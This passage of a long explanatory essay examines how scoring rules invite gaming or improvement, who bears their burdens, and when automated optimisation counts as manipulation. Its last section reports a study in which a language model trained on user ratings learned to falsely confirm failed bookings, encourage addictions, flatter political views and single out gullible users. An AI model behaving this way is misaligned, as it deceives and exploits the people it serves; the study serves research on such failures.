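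Whether the lender's rule rewards real improvement depends on why people who owe less on their cards repay more often. Large card payments may use up money that borrowers need for other debts. In that case, an applicant who works overtime to clear $1,000 of debt becomes a better risk. But careful people may both borrow less and repay more, in which case clearing the debt raises her score without changing how likely she is to default. By the causal definition, she has then gamed the lender, even though she honestly paid what she owed.

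Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on a symptom of the quality it measures can still produce improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause. A low resting heart rate, for example, is mostly a result of fitness. An insurer that rewarded it might still make its customers fitter, since exercise is the obvious way to lower one's heart rate. If a cheap pill did the same, many customers would take the pill. So an assessor needs to know which features cause the quality, and also how difficult or expensive it would be for people to change each feature.

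### Why a designer needs causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with a program for finding scoring rules that improve people could use it to discover causes. The program would take in records about a population and a list of how hard each change would be for people to make, then return a scoring rule that will improve them or report that none exists.

A program that could reliably find rules that lead people to improve could also be used to work out what causes what. For example, a user may know that open-source contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. The user specifies that people can change their contributions without effort, but that changing anything else takes more effort than it could ever be worth, and requests a rule that raises skill. If the program finds one, contributions must cause skill; if there is none, skill causes contributions.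 Repeating this for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram. The proof assumes that whenever one thing causes another, people can change the first in some way that raises the second. Since the direction of causation generally can't be determined from records alone, no program could reliably find improving rules that way.

A rule's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the rule helps anyone, because accuracy only requires that the features and the quality occur together. A designer can still find good incentives by running experiments, using what others have learned about causes, or being lucky. But even plausible incentives can fail. Miller and colleagues cite research by Timothy Gubler, Ian Larkin and Lamar Pierce as evidence that employers who reward punctuality don't get more productive workers.

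The formula for I(f) also suggests how to test a rule, since it measures the effect of being subject to the rule as a medical trial measures the effect of a drug. The lender could announce the new rule to a randomly chosen half of its applicants and keep the other half on the old one. If scores rise in the first half but repayment doesn't, the rule has produced gaming. Because a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, it would have to lend to a random sample from each half, whatever their scores.

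### A student who can study or cheat

Suppose the designer does know what causes what. It may still be unable to get the effort it wants, because it sees only the features and not how people produced them. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a person divides a limited budget of effort among several activities, and her features are

F_i = f_i(sum over j of α_ji × x_j)

Here x_j is the effort she spends on activity j, and α_ji is how much each unit of that effort adds to feature i. The function f_i always rises with effort, though extra effort may add less and less. The designer turns the features into a score, and the person being scored divides her effort to make that score as high as possible.

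Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. She can study, which helps with both, or she can cheat on the test or copy her homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark. If only one mark counts, she will cheat or copy to raise it. But if each counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. She will then spend all her time studying, although it isn't the quickest way to raise either mark. With these numbers, studying remains her best choice as long as neither mark makes up more than two-thirds of the grade.

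Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. So she won't study, no matter how the teacher weights the two marks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of swap is the only obstacle. If people can replace the desired effort with less of something else and get features at least as good, no rule that rewards higher features will produce that effort. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features will produce it. A more complicated formula can't produce any pattern of effort that a weighted sum couldn't, so the model doesn't support a designer's claim to need one to motivate people.

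The result depends on the designer knowing every α, which is itself causal knowledge, and on people dividing their effort perfectly. The designer also decides which effort is desirable, so the same mathematics would apply to a school that wanted students to memorize slogans.

### A perfectly accurate rule that improves nobody

The two-group example in a footnote by Levanon and Rosenfeld shows how much a rule can burden people without improving them. Suppose the two groups are the same size, qualified people start at 0.1 and unqualified people at −0.1, approval is still worth 2, and each unit of score still costs 1. The table shows what happens at different pass marks.

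| Pass mark | Qualified people | Unqualified people | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accepted, pay nothing | Accepted, pay 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | Accepted, pay 0.9 | Accepted, pay 1.1 | 50% |
| 2 | Accepted, pay 1.9 | Rejected, pay nothing | 100% |
| 2.2 | Rejected, pay nothing | Rejected, pay nothing | 50% |

At a pass mark of 2, each qualified person ends up only 0.1 better off than if she had accepted rejection. The rule meets the participation constraint, since nobody loses by responding to it. But nobody's qualifications change, and the only people who raise their scores were already qualified.

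Any mark above 1.9 and up to 2.1 is perfectly accurate, so the designer could lower the mark a little. Qualified people would still pay more than 1.8 at any mark in that range. A program that trained the classifier through people's best responses and counted only errors would not penalize this outcome.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* gives an exact definition of the social burden of a rule f:

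B(f) = E[min c(x, x′) over all x′ that f accepts, given y = 1]

This measure is the lowest cost at which each qualified person could get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. It is 0 at a pass mark of 0 and 1.9 at a pass mark of 2. It includes costs too high to be worth incurring, so it rises to 2.1 at a pass mark of 2.2 even though nobody incurs that cost.

The paper then proves that accuracy and burden rise together. When people respond to the pass mark, any mark more accurate than the one that would be best if nobody responded also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that features that go with a higher chance of being qualified are harder to reach, and that moving to worse ones takes no effort. The designer can choose any mark from the original to the most accurate one, and the paper recommends something in between for most purposes. An aid agency after a flood, for instance,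 has to screen out some false claims, but people who have lost everything can't go through a long process to prove it. The example with two scores has no such middle ground, since a mark of 1 burdens everyone more than a mark of 0 and is no more accurate. In a real population, people's scores are spread out, and raising the mark moderately usually improves accuracy somewhat.

Social burden is a limited measure of harm because it counts all effort alike. An hour of studying counts the same as an hour of copying, even if the student who studied has learned something she will use for years.

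### Unequal burdens

The same pass mark can be much harder for some groups to reach, partly because equally qualified people may start with different scores. A careful job applicant writing in her second language may make grammatical mistakes, and a rule that treats these as a sign of carelessness will lower her score. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* examines 301,536 American credit scores and finds that, among people who repaid their debts, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If each extra point takes everyone the same effort, every increase in the pass mark widens the gap between how much effort creditworthy black borrowers and creditworthy white borrowers need to get a loan. The real gap could be wider, because black Americans earn less on average and so may find it harder to pay off debt.

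The second reason is that the same change can cost some people more than others. Suppose each unit of score costs people in a richer group 0.8 and people in a poorer group 1.2, with the rest of the footnote example unchanged. Then no single pass mark sorts both groups correctly. At a mark of 2, an unqualified person in the richer group gets in at a cost of 1.68, while a qualified person in the poorer group gives up because it would cost her 2.28, more than approval is worth. Raising the mark to 2.5 keeps out unqualified people in the richer group but still excludes everyone in the poorer one. Lowering it to 1.7 sorts the poorer group correctly but admits everyone in the richer one.

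*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) uses a more general model, in which the designer's best rule admits some unqualified people from the group with lower costs and rejects some qualified people from the other. This happens even if the designer knows each group's exact costs, as long as it has to apply one rule to everybody. Hu and colleagues have in mind cases such as college admissions, where some families can pay for courses that raise test scores without making students better prepared.

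A subsidy meant to help the poorer group can harm it. Suppose the designer has chosen a mark of 1.7 and now pays a third of the poorer group's costs, which lowers their cost per unit to 0.8, the same as the richer group's. With equal costs, the designer can raise the mark to 2.5 and sort everyone correctly. Qualified people in the richer group used to pay 1.28 and now pay 1.92. Those in the poorer group still pay 1.92, because the higher mark cancels out the subsidy. A mark of 2.55 would be just as accurate and would leave them worse off than before the subsidy. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can benefit only the designer and harm both groups, including the one that receives it.

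In *The Algorithm Game*, the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe a similar inequality. Gaming an algorithm takes information, time and money, so richer and better-educated people are usually better at it. They also expect people to call gaming by the poor cheating and the same behavior by the rich shrewd.

### Designers whose goals differ from society's

*Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) questions the assumption made so far that the quality the designer wants to measure is worth measuring. It adds a third party, society, to the usual game between designer and subject. Society relies on the designer to find people with some valuable quality, but the designer may be looking for something else.

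The main example is an elite law firm that prefers to hire people from wealthy backgrounds and treats familiarity with golf as a sign of wealth. Some law schools offer golf lessons to students who didn't grow up with the game. A talented student from a poor family takes the lessons, gets on well with a partner at her interview, and is hired. In the usual two-player model she has gamed the firm, since the lessons didn't give her the background it was looking for. But she is an excellent lawyer, so the firm has hired the person society would have wanted it to choose. An applicant with a weak record who grew up playing golf might also get the job, and he wouldn't have gamed the firm because he has the background it wanted.

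Considering the third party also helps explain what is wrong when the designer and the subjects are both satisfied. Universities that give nearly everyone high grades please their students, who may later donate, and the students have better records to show employers. But employers can no longer tell from a transcript who did well. In one set of 200 American colleges and universities, the share of A grades rose from 15% in 1960 to 43% in 2009.

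Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that society has no single set of goals. People who disagree about what law firms should look for will also disagree about whether the golf lessons were gaming, much as critics of Grant's test of legitimate purpose disagree about what courts are for. The model is more useful when a designer doesn't follow its own stated purpose. A firm that claims to hire on legal ability can't easily object to a good lawyer who learned golf. Laufer and colleagues add that pursuing a concealed goal might itself be manipulation, if manipulation is hidden influence. Concealed goals are hard to prove, because every test is imperfect and a designer can blame a test's odd results on measurement error. But random errors should favor different kinds of people at different times, so measurement error is a less convincing excuse if the mistakes keep favoring the same kind and the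 designer benefits.

Gaming may not always be bad, and Bambauer and Zarsky use the word neutrally. In their example, a man's health score depends on his shopping and his fitness tracker, so he buys carrots he doesn't eat and straps the tracker to his dog. This is gaming because his health stays the same. They point out that people's motives for gaming a system can range from parasitic to noble. Gaming also gives people some control over how others judge them, which they count as a benefit to be weighed against the loss of accuracy.

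Cofone and Strandburg go further in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, arguing that gaming can make decisions more accurate and that it harms society only if it makes the score a worse guide to what people deserve. When the lender raised its pass mark to 80, it shut out a borrower who owed $2,500 and was always a good risk. If she moves $1,000 to a store card, she gets the loan, which corrects the lender's mistake. But people who won't repay can also move debt to a store card, and the lender raised the mark because of them. An assessor would need to know which group is larger before concluding that gaming makes the lender's decisions better overall.

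Designers often say they must keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Cofone and Strandburg think this danger is exaggerated, because most people can change only a few of the facts that go into a score, and because designers have their own interests in secrecy. A designer that conceals its whole rule also can't take much credit for motivating people to improve, since they can't work toward a standard they don't know. It could instead publish the parts that reward real improvement and conceal those that are easy to fake.

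### When people can choose between gaming and improving

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can game the score, improve or do nothing. Improving is harder than gaming but tends to raise the score further. The main finding is that a firm that anticipates these choices sets a stricter pass mark, which pushes unqualified people toward improvement even though the firm is only maximizing its own profit.

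The lender's applicants show how this can happen. Suppose again that a loan is worth $300 to an applicant. Applicants can hide at most $1,000 of debt, which costs $30 and adds 10 points. Each further point requires paying off debt, which costs $20 in overtime. If the pass mark is 70, an applicant with 60 points only hides debt. If it is 80, she needs another 10 points, so she also pays off $1,000. Her total cost is then $230, which is still less than the loan is worth. If owing less makes people safer borrowers, the higher pass mark has made her one.

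Raising the mark from 70 to 80 has the opposite effect on an applicant with 50 points. At 70, he would have hidden $1,000 and paid off another $1,000, also for $230. At 80, he would have to pay off $2,000, which raises his cost to $430, so he gives up. Whether a stricter mark produces more improvement overall therefore depends on how many people are in each position.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also find that some common fairness requirements can reduce improvement. If a firm must accept the same share of people from two groups, it may do so by lowering the passing mark for the disadvantaged group, whose members then have less reason to improve. A firm that takes people's responses into account can meet the same requirement and keep the incentive. The model assumes that anyone who chooses to improve becomes qualified, but most training courses would not qualify everyone who takes them.

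*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that a person who changes her features becomes as likely to be qualified as people who already had those features, instead of sorting actions into gaming and improvement in advance. With a single feature, the most accurate pass mark then lies between the one that would be best if nobody responded and the one that would be best if every response were gaming. This compromise is sensible if the assumption holds, but Miller and colleagues say a designer has to establish that it does. It would be false for an applicant who moved her debt to a store card, because she would appear to have less debt but be as likely to default as before.

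Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, let someone other than the designer decide which changes are desirable. This partly answers the worry that designers choose goals to suit themselves. The outside party also decides how to measure whether different groups have equal incentives to make those changes. But the designer still chooses how much inequality to tolerate, then looks for the best rule within that limit. In calculations using census data, requiring equal incentives reduced accuracy most when the groups already differed in the features the outside party wanted to encourage, which may be where equal incentives are most needed.

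All three papers calculate how people would respond instead of observing them. Studies of real people show that they do respond to scores. According to Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, Goergen and colleagues (2025) found that candidates for jobs and college places present themselves as more analytical when they think an algorithm is assessing them. In the Kenyan experiment on phone use, people changed their calls and texts to earn a reward. But people can present themselves as analytical without thinking more clearly, and making more calls doesn't make anyone a high earner. These studies don't show how often a score makes people better at what it measures.

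### Whether improvement makes a score legitimate

A score can produce real improvement and still be illegitimate. Suppose the lender falsely tells borrowers that anyone still in debt on Friday will permanently lose 20 points, and many hurry to pay off their debts, which does make them safer borrowers. The lender has still frightened them with a lie, which is manipulation on every account that covers the false deadline. An honest rule can also require too much effort for the improvement it produces. If $200 worth of overtime lowers an applicant's chance of defaulting from 10% to 9.9%, she has improved, but hardly enough to justify the work. And people can improve at something the designer has no legitimate reason to ask for, as the law firm's applicants do when they become better golfers.

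Improvement isn't always necessary, either. A hospital that ranks patients by how urgently they need treatment isn't trying to change them, and nobody objects to the ranking for that reason. A lender that uses its existing records to find good borrowers, and accepts them at no cost to them, doesn't wrong them by leaving them unchanged.

Improvement matters most when a rule imposes a heavy burden, because the designer then needs to justify that burden. If people don't improve, the main justification left is accuracy, and its value depends on how much the designer's mistakes would harm others. Airlines may reasonably make good pilots spend months proving that they can fly, since passengers could die if the airline hired a bad one. It is much harder to justify making creditworthy people spend 1.9 to get a loan worth 2 so that a lender can avoid a few defaults.

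A burdensome rule of this kind is not manipulative on most accounts, as long as the designer is honest about it. The qualified people in the footnote example understand the rule and respond sensibly, but complain that it wastes their effort. It would be different if the lender knew that card debt doesn't cause defaults, but told applicants that paying it off would make them safer borrowers. Applicants would then be working overtime partly because of a claim the lender knew was false.

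## Deciding whether steering that nobody intended is manipulation

A lender that knowingly tells applicants something false has chosen to mislead them. But many designers let software choose wording, pictures and layout by trying combinations and keeping whichever gets the most people to respond. The software can arrive at a manipulative tactic that no employee thought of. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as manipulation and, if so, who is doing it.

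### A screen that nobody chose

Suppose the lender's app offers extra loans to existing borrowers. Staff prepare 20 headlines, 20 photographs and 10 labels for the button that declines the offer, each harmless on its own. Over several months, a program runs A/B tests on the combinations and keeps the ones that get more people to accept a loan.

The winning screen has a photograph of a small child, the headline "They're counting on you", taken from a page about saving, and a button that reads "No, I'm fine as I am". Of the users who see it, 6% accept the loan, compared with 4% for a plain screen. When the lender later interviews some of them, many parents say that refusing the loan felt like letting their children down, although the money would not help the children. No employee had put the three pieces together, and the program has data only on acceptances, not on guilt.

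If a copywriter had designed this screen to make parents feel guilty, it would count as manipulative on most accounts, because it relies on a misplaced emotion and makes refusing unpleasant.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Several philosophers include intention in the definition of manipulation. Noggle in 1996 called it an attempt to lead someone astray, and Renzo calls it intentional interference. The program has no intentions and the staff meant no harm, so on these definitions nobody has manipulated the parents. This fits the idea that calling something manipulation accuses somebody. But it also means that if two parents saw the same screen, felt the same guilt and took the same loan, only the one whose lender employed a copywriter to make parents feel guilty would have been manipulated. The lender also loses this excuse once a manager reads the interviews and keeps the screen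 because guilt sells loans, since somebody then intends the effect.

Some cases suggest that manipulation doesn't require a conscious intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Small children can also be manipulative before they can make complicated plans. But Joan and the children still have motives, even if they don't recognize them. The testing program has no motives, so these cases don't show that software can manipulate.

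One could drop the requirement altogether and define manipulation by its effect. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University blog, Pepp and colleagues explain why few philosophers have done this. They imagine Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling the former partner he used to drink with and is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's looks bypassed Daniel's reasoning, but the stranger didn't manipulate him.

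They solve this by adding a second condition. A feature is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency helps explain why the feature is there. The stranger's face fails the second condition because its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks the way it does. In contrast, they imagine an Instagram algorithm whose engineer expected it to find videos that people were already interested in. It learns to show users videos urging insurrection because people keep watching them, whether fascinated or appalled, so the videos' hold on people's attention explains why they are there.

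The guilt screen meets both conditions if guilt is what makes it work. The lender's records show that the program kept the screen because of its acceptance rate. To test whether guilt raised that rate, the lender could replace the photograph of the child with one of a lake. If acceptances fell back to 4%, the child's photograph was responsible for the increase, and the interviews suggest that guilt was the reason. If the photograph had instead been in the app since its launch because the founder liked it, and nobody had ever measured its effect, then on this account it would be no more manipulative than Daniel's stranger, even if it made parents feel just as guilty. That may seem odd to the parents, but the distinction is useful in practice because a program that selects for acceptances may find another guilt trip if the lender removes this one.

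A compromise is to reserve the word "manipulation" for beings with intentions and say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. The encyclopedia attributes this view to Pepp and colleagues, although their blog post says that algorithms can literally manipulate people. The encyclopedia also says that Sven Nyholm writes of "manipulation-like" influences. That term fits the guilt screen well enough, but the assessor still has to decide which similarities to manipulation matter. The screen is open to the objection that manipulation spoils people's decisions, but it may not be open to the objection that manipulation shows one person's contempt for another.

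Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, avoids the difficulty by separating manipulating from being manipulated. He argues that Othello's false belief about his wife would be just as manipulated if Iago turned out to be an android. Klenk proposes that people's behavior is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. The parents could then be manipulated even if nobody was manipulating them, but an assessor would have to identify the injustice. For example, a lender might have a duty not to profit from its customers' worries about their children. Anyone who denies this duty will reject the verdict, and the argument will then be about what the lender owes its customers instead of the program's mind.

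### Indifference and recklessness

Klenk has also proposed a definition of manipulating that asks what the influencer fails to care about. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he gives two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- He disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it.

The first condition still requires an aim. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a function so that the condition also covers software. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers locked in, whatever its designers intended. He also now calls such influence "indifferent" rather than "careless", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

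The testing program's function is to raise acceptances, and nothing in it favors screens that help people see whether they should borrow. On Klenk's view, the guilt screen is therefore manipulative. But if the winner had been a clear table comparing the cost of the loan with the user's existing debts, the program would have kept it for the same reason, so the table would be manipulative too. Klenk accepts a similar verdict about a politician who uses sound arguments only to win votes, and he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, but he admits that his view may cover too much. As it stands, the view is a better criticism of the lender's testing procedure than of any particular screen. To judge a screen, an assessor can do as Klenk suggests and compare the method chosen with the one that somebody trying to reveal reasons would have chosen. The table does well on this comparison, and the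 guilt screen does badly.

According to the encyclopedia, Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate others by aiming to get them to do what he wants while being reckless about how he does it, perhaps without being aware of that aim. The manager who ordered the tests wanted more people to accept loans, and she let a program choose among 4,000 combinations with no check except the acceptance rate. If that was reckless, she manipulated the parents, even though she had never seen the screen. The encyclopedia also mentions the related possibility that software is manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

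Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, separates recklessness from negligence along the lines of criminal law. A reckless person knows of an unreasonable risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent one may not know of it but should. The manager was reckless if earlier tests had produced guilt trips and she ignored the danger, and negligent if it never occurred to her. Ashton also points out that automation can turn a tiny risk into a large one through repetition. If each test has a 1% chance of producing a manipulative winner, and the lender runs 200 independent tests a year, the chance of at least one such winner is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The manager therefore can't reasonably dismiss the risk over a year, even if she could for a single test.

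Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to measure blame for a result that nobody intended. They compare what someone did with something else she could have done:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

δ is how much less likely the bad result would have been under the alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost her, and the larger N is, the less that cost excuses her. Suppose that an employee could have reviewed every winning screen for $5,000 a year and caught nine out of ten manipulative ones. The risk in each test would have fallen to 0.1%, and the risk over the year from 87% to about 18%, so δ is about 0.68, using the unrounded figures. If N is $100,000, her blame is 0.68 × 0.95, or about 0.65 out of 1. If she had several alternatives, her blame is the highest figure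 that any of them gives.

The choice of N is a moral judgment, so the exact number means little. But the formula clarifies what the manager has to show to be excused. It uses the probabilities she assigned before she acted, so if she was certain that no test could go wrong, δ and her blame are both zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore assume that a person's beliefs are reasonable. That assumption is open to question if the manager says she never thought about what could go wrong.

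### Checklists for intent

Those who think manipulation requires intent can still ask whether software has something close enough to intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behavior if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. They want to distinguish systematic patterns from chance, and they don't claim that the system has a mind.

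Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that a system intended an action if it meets three conditions:

1. The system took the action.
2. It could have done something else.
3. By its own estimates, no other available action had a better expected result.

This definition doesn't identify which effects of the action the system intended. To identify them, they imagine that an effect would occur at the level the action would produce, even if the system did something else. If some alternative action would then be at least as good, the system took the original action for the sake of that effect.

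Suppose the lender installs a more elaborate program whose response model predicts both whether users will accept and how guilty they will feel. It predicts 4 acceptances per 100 users for the plain screen and 6 for the guilt screen. Now suppose users would feel equally guilty whichever screen they saw. If the model then predicts 6 acceptances for the plain screen too, the program has no reason to prefer the guilt screen, so it intended to affect their guilt. If the model predicts only 5, something else must also matter, perhaps that the photograph attracts attention. If the plain screen reaches 6 only when both guilt and attention are the same for the two screens, the program intended to affect both. The model may also predict that guilty users will sleep badly. Holding their sleep constant would leave the predictions at 4 and 6, so the bad sleep is an unintended side effect.

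To intend a particular outcome, the system must also treat that outcome as possible and rank it at least as high as any other it treats as possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails.

Ashton's basic definition, as Carroll and colleagues summarize it, has four conditions for intending a result:

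1. The system has alternative actions.
2. It can observe whether the result occurs.
3. It foresees that its action will cause the result.
4. The result benefits the system.

The original testing program fails the second and third conditions for intending guilt because it neither measures nor predicts guilt. It could at most intend acceptances, and even that is doubtful because comparing past acceptance rates may not count as foreseeing anything. The elaborate program foresees guilt, but it can observe guilt only if the lender gives it a measure such as a questionnaire. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) lists other requirements that Ashton sets for a definition of intent, including that a system can intend an unlikely result and that intent doesn't depend on success. A program could therefore intend to make parents feel guilty even if its screen left them all unmoved.

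Both checklists require access that outsiders rarely have. To apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, an auditor needs to know the system's probabilities, the values it gives to outcomes and the actions open to it. She must also choose which alternatives to compare, which can change the answer. If she compared the guilt screen only with others that made parents equally guilty, guilt would no longer explain the program's preference, so under the definition the program would not intend to cause it. To apply Ashton's, she needs to know what data the system receives, what it predicts and what counts as a benefit to it. Carroll and colleagues note that language models and some systems that learn by trial and error have no explicit model of the world to inspect.

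One test that doesn't require knowing what the system values comes from *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), which defines a kind of intent that covers side effects. In law, a man has *oblique intent* to kill if he bombs a plane for the insurance money knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die, even though their deaths aren't his purpose. If the lender's model predicted with near certainty that guilty users would sleep badly, their bad sleep would count as obliquely intended. Another test, which Carroll and colleagues draw from work by Kenton and others, uses only the system's behavior. An auditor changes how the system's actions affect people and checks whether it adapts to keep its influence. If she bans photographs of children and the program soon settles on a headline about aging parents, the guilt is unlikely to be an accident. She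 doesn't need to read any code, but she needs the lender's permission to run the program under new conditions.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Intent is one of four features that Carroll and colleagues find in definitions of manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm. They don't combine the four into their own definition, because requiring any one of them causes problems, and so does leaving it out.

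An incentive to change people is worth looking for because much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice probably comes from incentives in training, and removing the incentive could prevent it. But an incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, since a system may never act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, since a program with random settings could, by an enormous fluke, behave as manipulatively as possible. Someone who cares only about the effect on people will see no reason to ask what caused it.

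Leaving out intent makes a definition too broad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that does something covert, harmful and rewarded by its objective, but only while trying out actions at random. This seems more like an accident than manipulation. The same description fits the lender's program when it first showed the guilt screen to a few hundred users, but not after it adopted the screen because of the results. The argument against requiring intent is that nobody agrees on how to measure it or how much is enough, which makes intent a poor target for anyone trying to reduce manipulation.

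They are most sympathetic to requiring covertness. They argue that influence is persuasion when people know about it and agree to it, and coercion when people know about it but don't agree. But users may not know how a system makes decisions, how its designers trained it, or even that it is running, and it isn't clear which of these matters. Asking users whether a system changed their behavior is also unreliable, because people tend to say yes.

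Klenk rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden, partly because open guilt trips are neither persuasion nor coercion. He also objects that, under this requirement, an act would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim noticed it, and we might then blame her for failing to notice. The guilt screen supports his view, because parents looking at it can see the child and feel the guilt, though they don't know that a program selected the screen from thousands.

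Most people worry about manipulation because of the harm it does. By one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this to the parents means choosing an alternative to compare with the guilt screen, such as the plain screen or no offer at all, and deciding what counts as better off. In politics or news, people will disagree about both choices. Requiring harm would also exclude manipulation that benefits its target. Some researchers have therefore suggested treating all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would condemn a program that arranges math exercises so that students learn more, even though the program would be useless if it didn't influence them.

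### What a designer can claim not to know

A designer with an explicit response model will find it harder to claim ignorance than one without. If the elaborate program's model predicts that a screen will make parents feel guilty, the lender can't say that it couldn't have known. Saying that nobody looked at the prediction may not excuse the lender either. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat willful blindness as knowledge, and it is hard to see why a moral judgment should be more lenient toward a company that paid for a forecast, used it to sell loans and avoided reading it.

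Knowing about an effect is still different from aiming at it. A lender could use the same model to reject any screen that was likely to make people feel guilty. If a program scores screens only by acceptances, it will select screens that cause guilt whenever guilt increases acceptances. Subtracting enough points for guilt will make the program avoid those screens.

Many response models predict only whether people will accept, so the lender knows that a screen will work but not why. This ignorance is a good defense if manipulation requires an intention to lead people astray. It is a bad one on Klenk's account or Baron's, because both object to not caring why the screen works. The lender could also easily have found out why by reading its own screen.

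A large learned model is harder to judge when it has no variable that anyone could recognize as guilt. When a program follows fixed rules, an assessor can ask what the programmer knew when writing them, as a Singapore court did in a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades. Ashton cites the view that this approach depends on the rules being fixed and that programs that learn may need different treatment. He also warns that an algorithm might avoid a finding of direct intent because its estimate of how likely a result is was wrong. Similarly, if designers were responsible only for effects that their models explicitly predicted, they would have a reason to prefer models that nobody could read.

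It makes more sense to ask designers of opaque systems what they did to find out. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems that behave unpredictably, and Pepp and colleagues say that companies are responsible for taking precautions before releasing software that might manipulate people. The lender can look at winning screens, interview users and check how many later regret their loans without understanding how the model works. These checks would catch the guilt screen but might miss a program that made users slightly more anxious about money each week through hundreds of screens that all looked harmless. A lender that had checked carefully and missed this would have a real excuse until it saw evidence of the effect. If it then left the program running, it could no longer say that nobody had chosen the effect.

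## Assessing AI systems trained on the reactions of their users

The lender's testing program could only combine headlines, photographs and buttons that its staff had prepared. A chatbot writes its own messages, so a company that trains one on its users' reactions can end up with tactics that no employee wrote. Companies train chatbots this way because users rate replies for free, while paid reviewers are expensive, and because people use a chatbot more if they like it. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores many of the model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. If the score is a user's thumbs up, training rewards anything that gets one, whether a useful answer, a compliment or a lie that the user doesn't catch.

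### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training, so it began by giving acceptable replies in nearly every conversation. Other language models served as the model of human response by playing the users and predicting how satisfied each one would be.

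In each round of training, the model held 160 conversations per type of situation, and the program picked out the ten with the highest ratings and the ten with the lowest. It adjusted the model toward the first group and away from the second, and the adjusted model held the next round of conversations. Nothing in the program referred to deceiving anyone. The model found new tactics only through random variation in its replies.

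The researchers used four settings, with about 128,000 starting situations among them.

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes an urge, such as drinking or gambling, and likes replies that support it | To encourage the urge, sometimes with advice on acting on it |
| Booking assistance | Asks for a booking that fails without the user seeing it | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to avoid the subject |
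| Action advice | Asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoys it if he does | To leave out the drawbacks and encourage him |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion in the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Gemma-2 models more than three times as large, and early trials of a different training method gave similar results. Williams and colleagues blame the ratings, which reward the wrong things, and expect better training methods to make the tactics more effective.

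The booking setting is the simplest example of the process. A user asks for a flight, and the model calls a booking tool. The tool returns an error that only the model can see. Users tend to give low ratings when they hear about the error and are pleased when they hear that they have a ticket. The error message also restricts what the model can suggest next, leaving it fewer honest ways to satisfy the user. Over the training rounds, the model mentioned the error less often and falsely confirmed bookings more often. In other conversations it kept asking for travel details as if there had been no error, or questioned the trip itself, asking, for example, whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

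### Targeting a small minority

In these first tests, every user gave ratings that rewarded bad behavior. That is plausible for the booking setting, where users can't see the errors, but less so for therapy talk, where many people would prefer honest advice. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into vulnerable users, who were described in their profiles as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement, and others, who were described as independent and rewarded sound advice. One vulnerable user was a 49-year-old IT manager with high blood pressure who asked whether it was too late to quit smoking. According to his profile, he tended to follow suggestions without questioning them when he felt anxious about his age and career.

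Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the profiles didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups. Being few doesn't protect vulnerable users, because a model that can recognize them can exploit them without lowering its ratings from other users.

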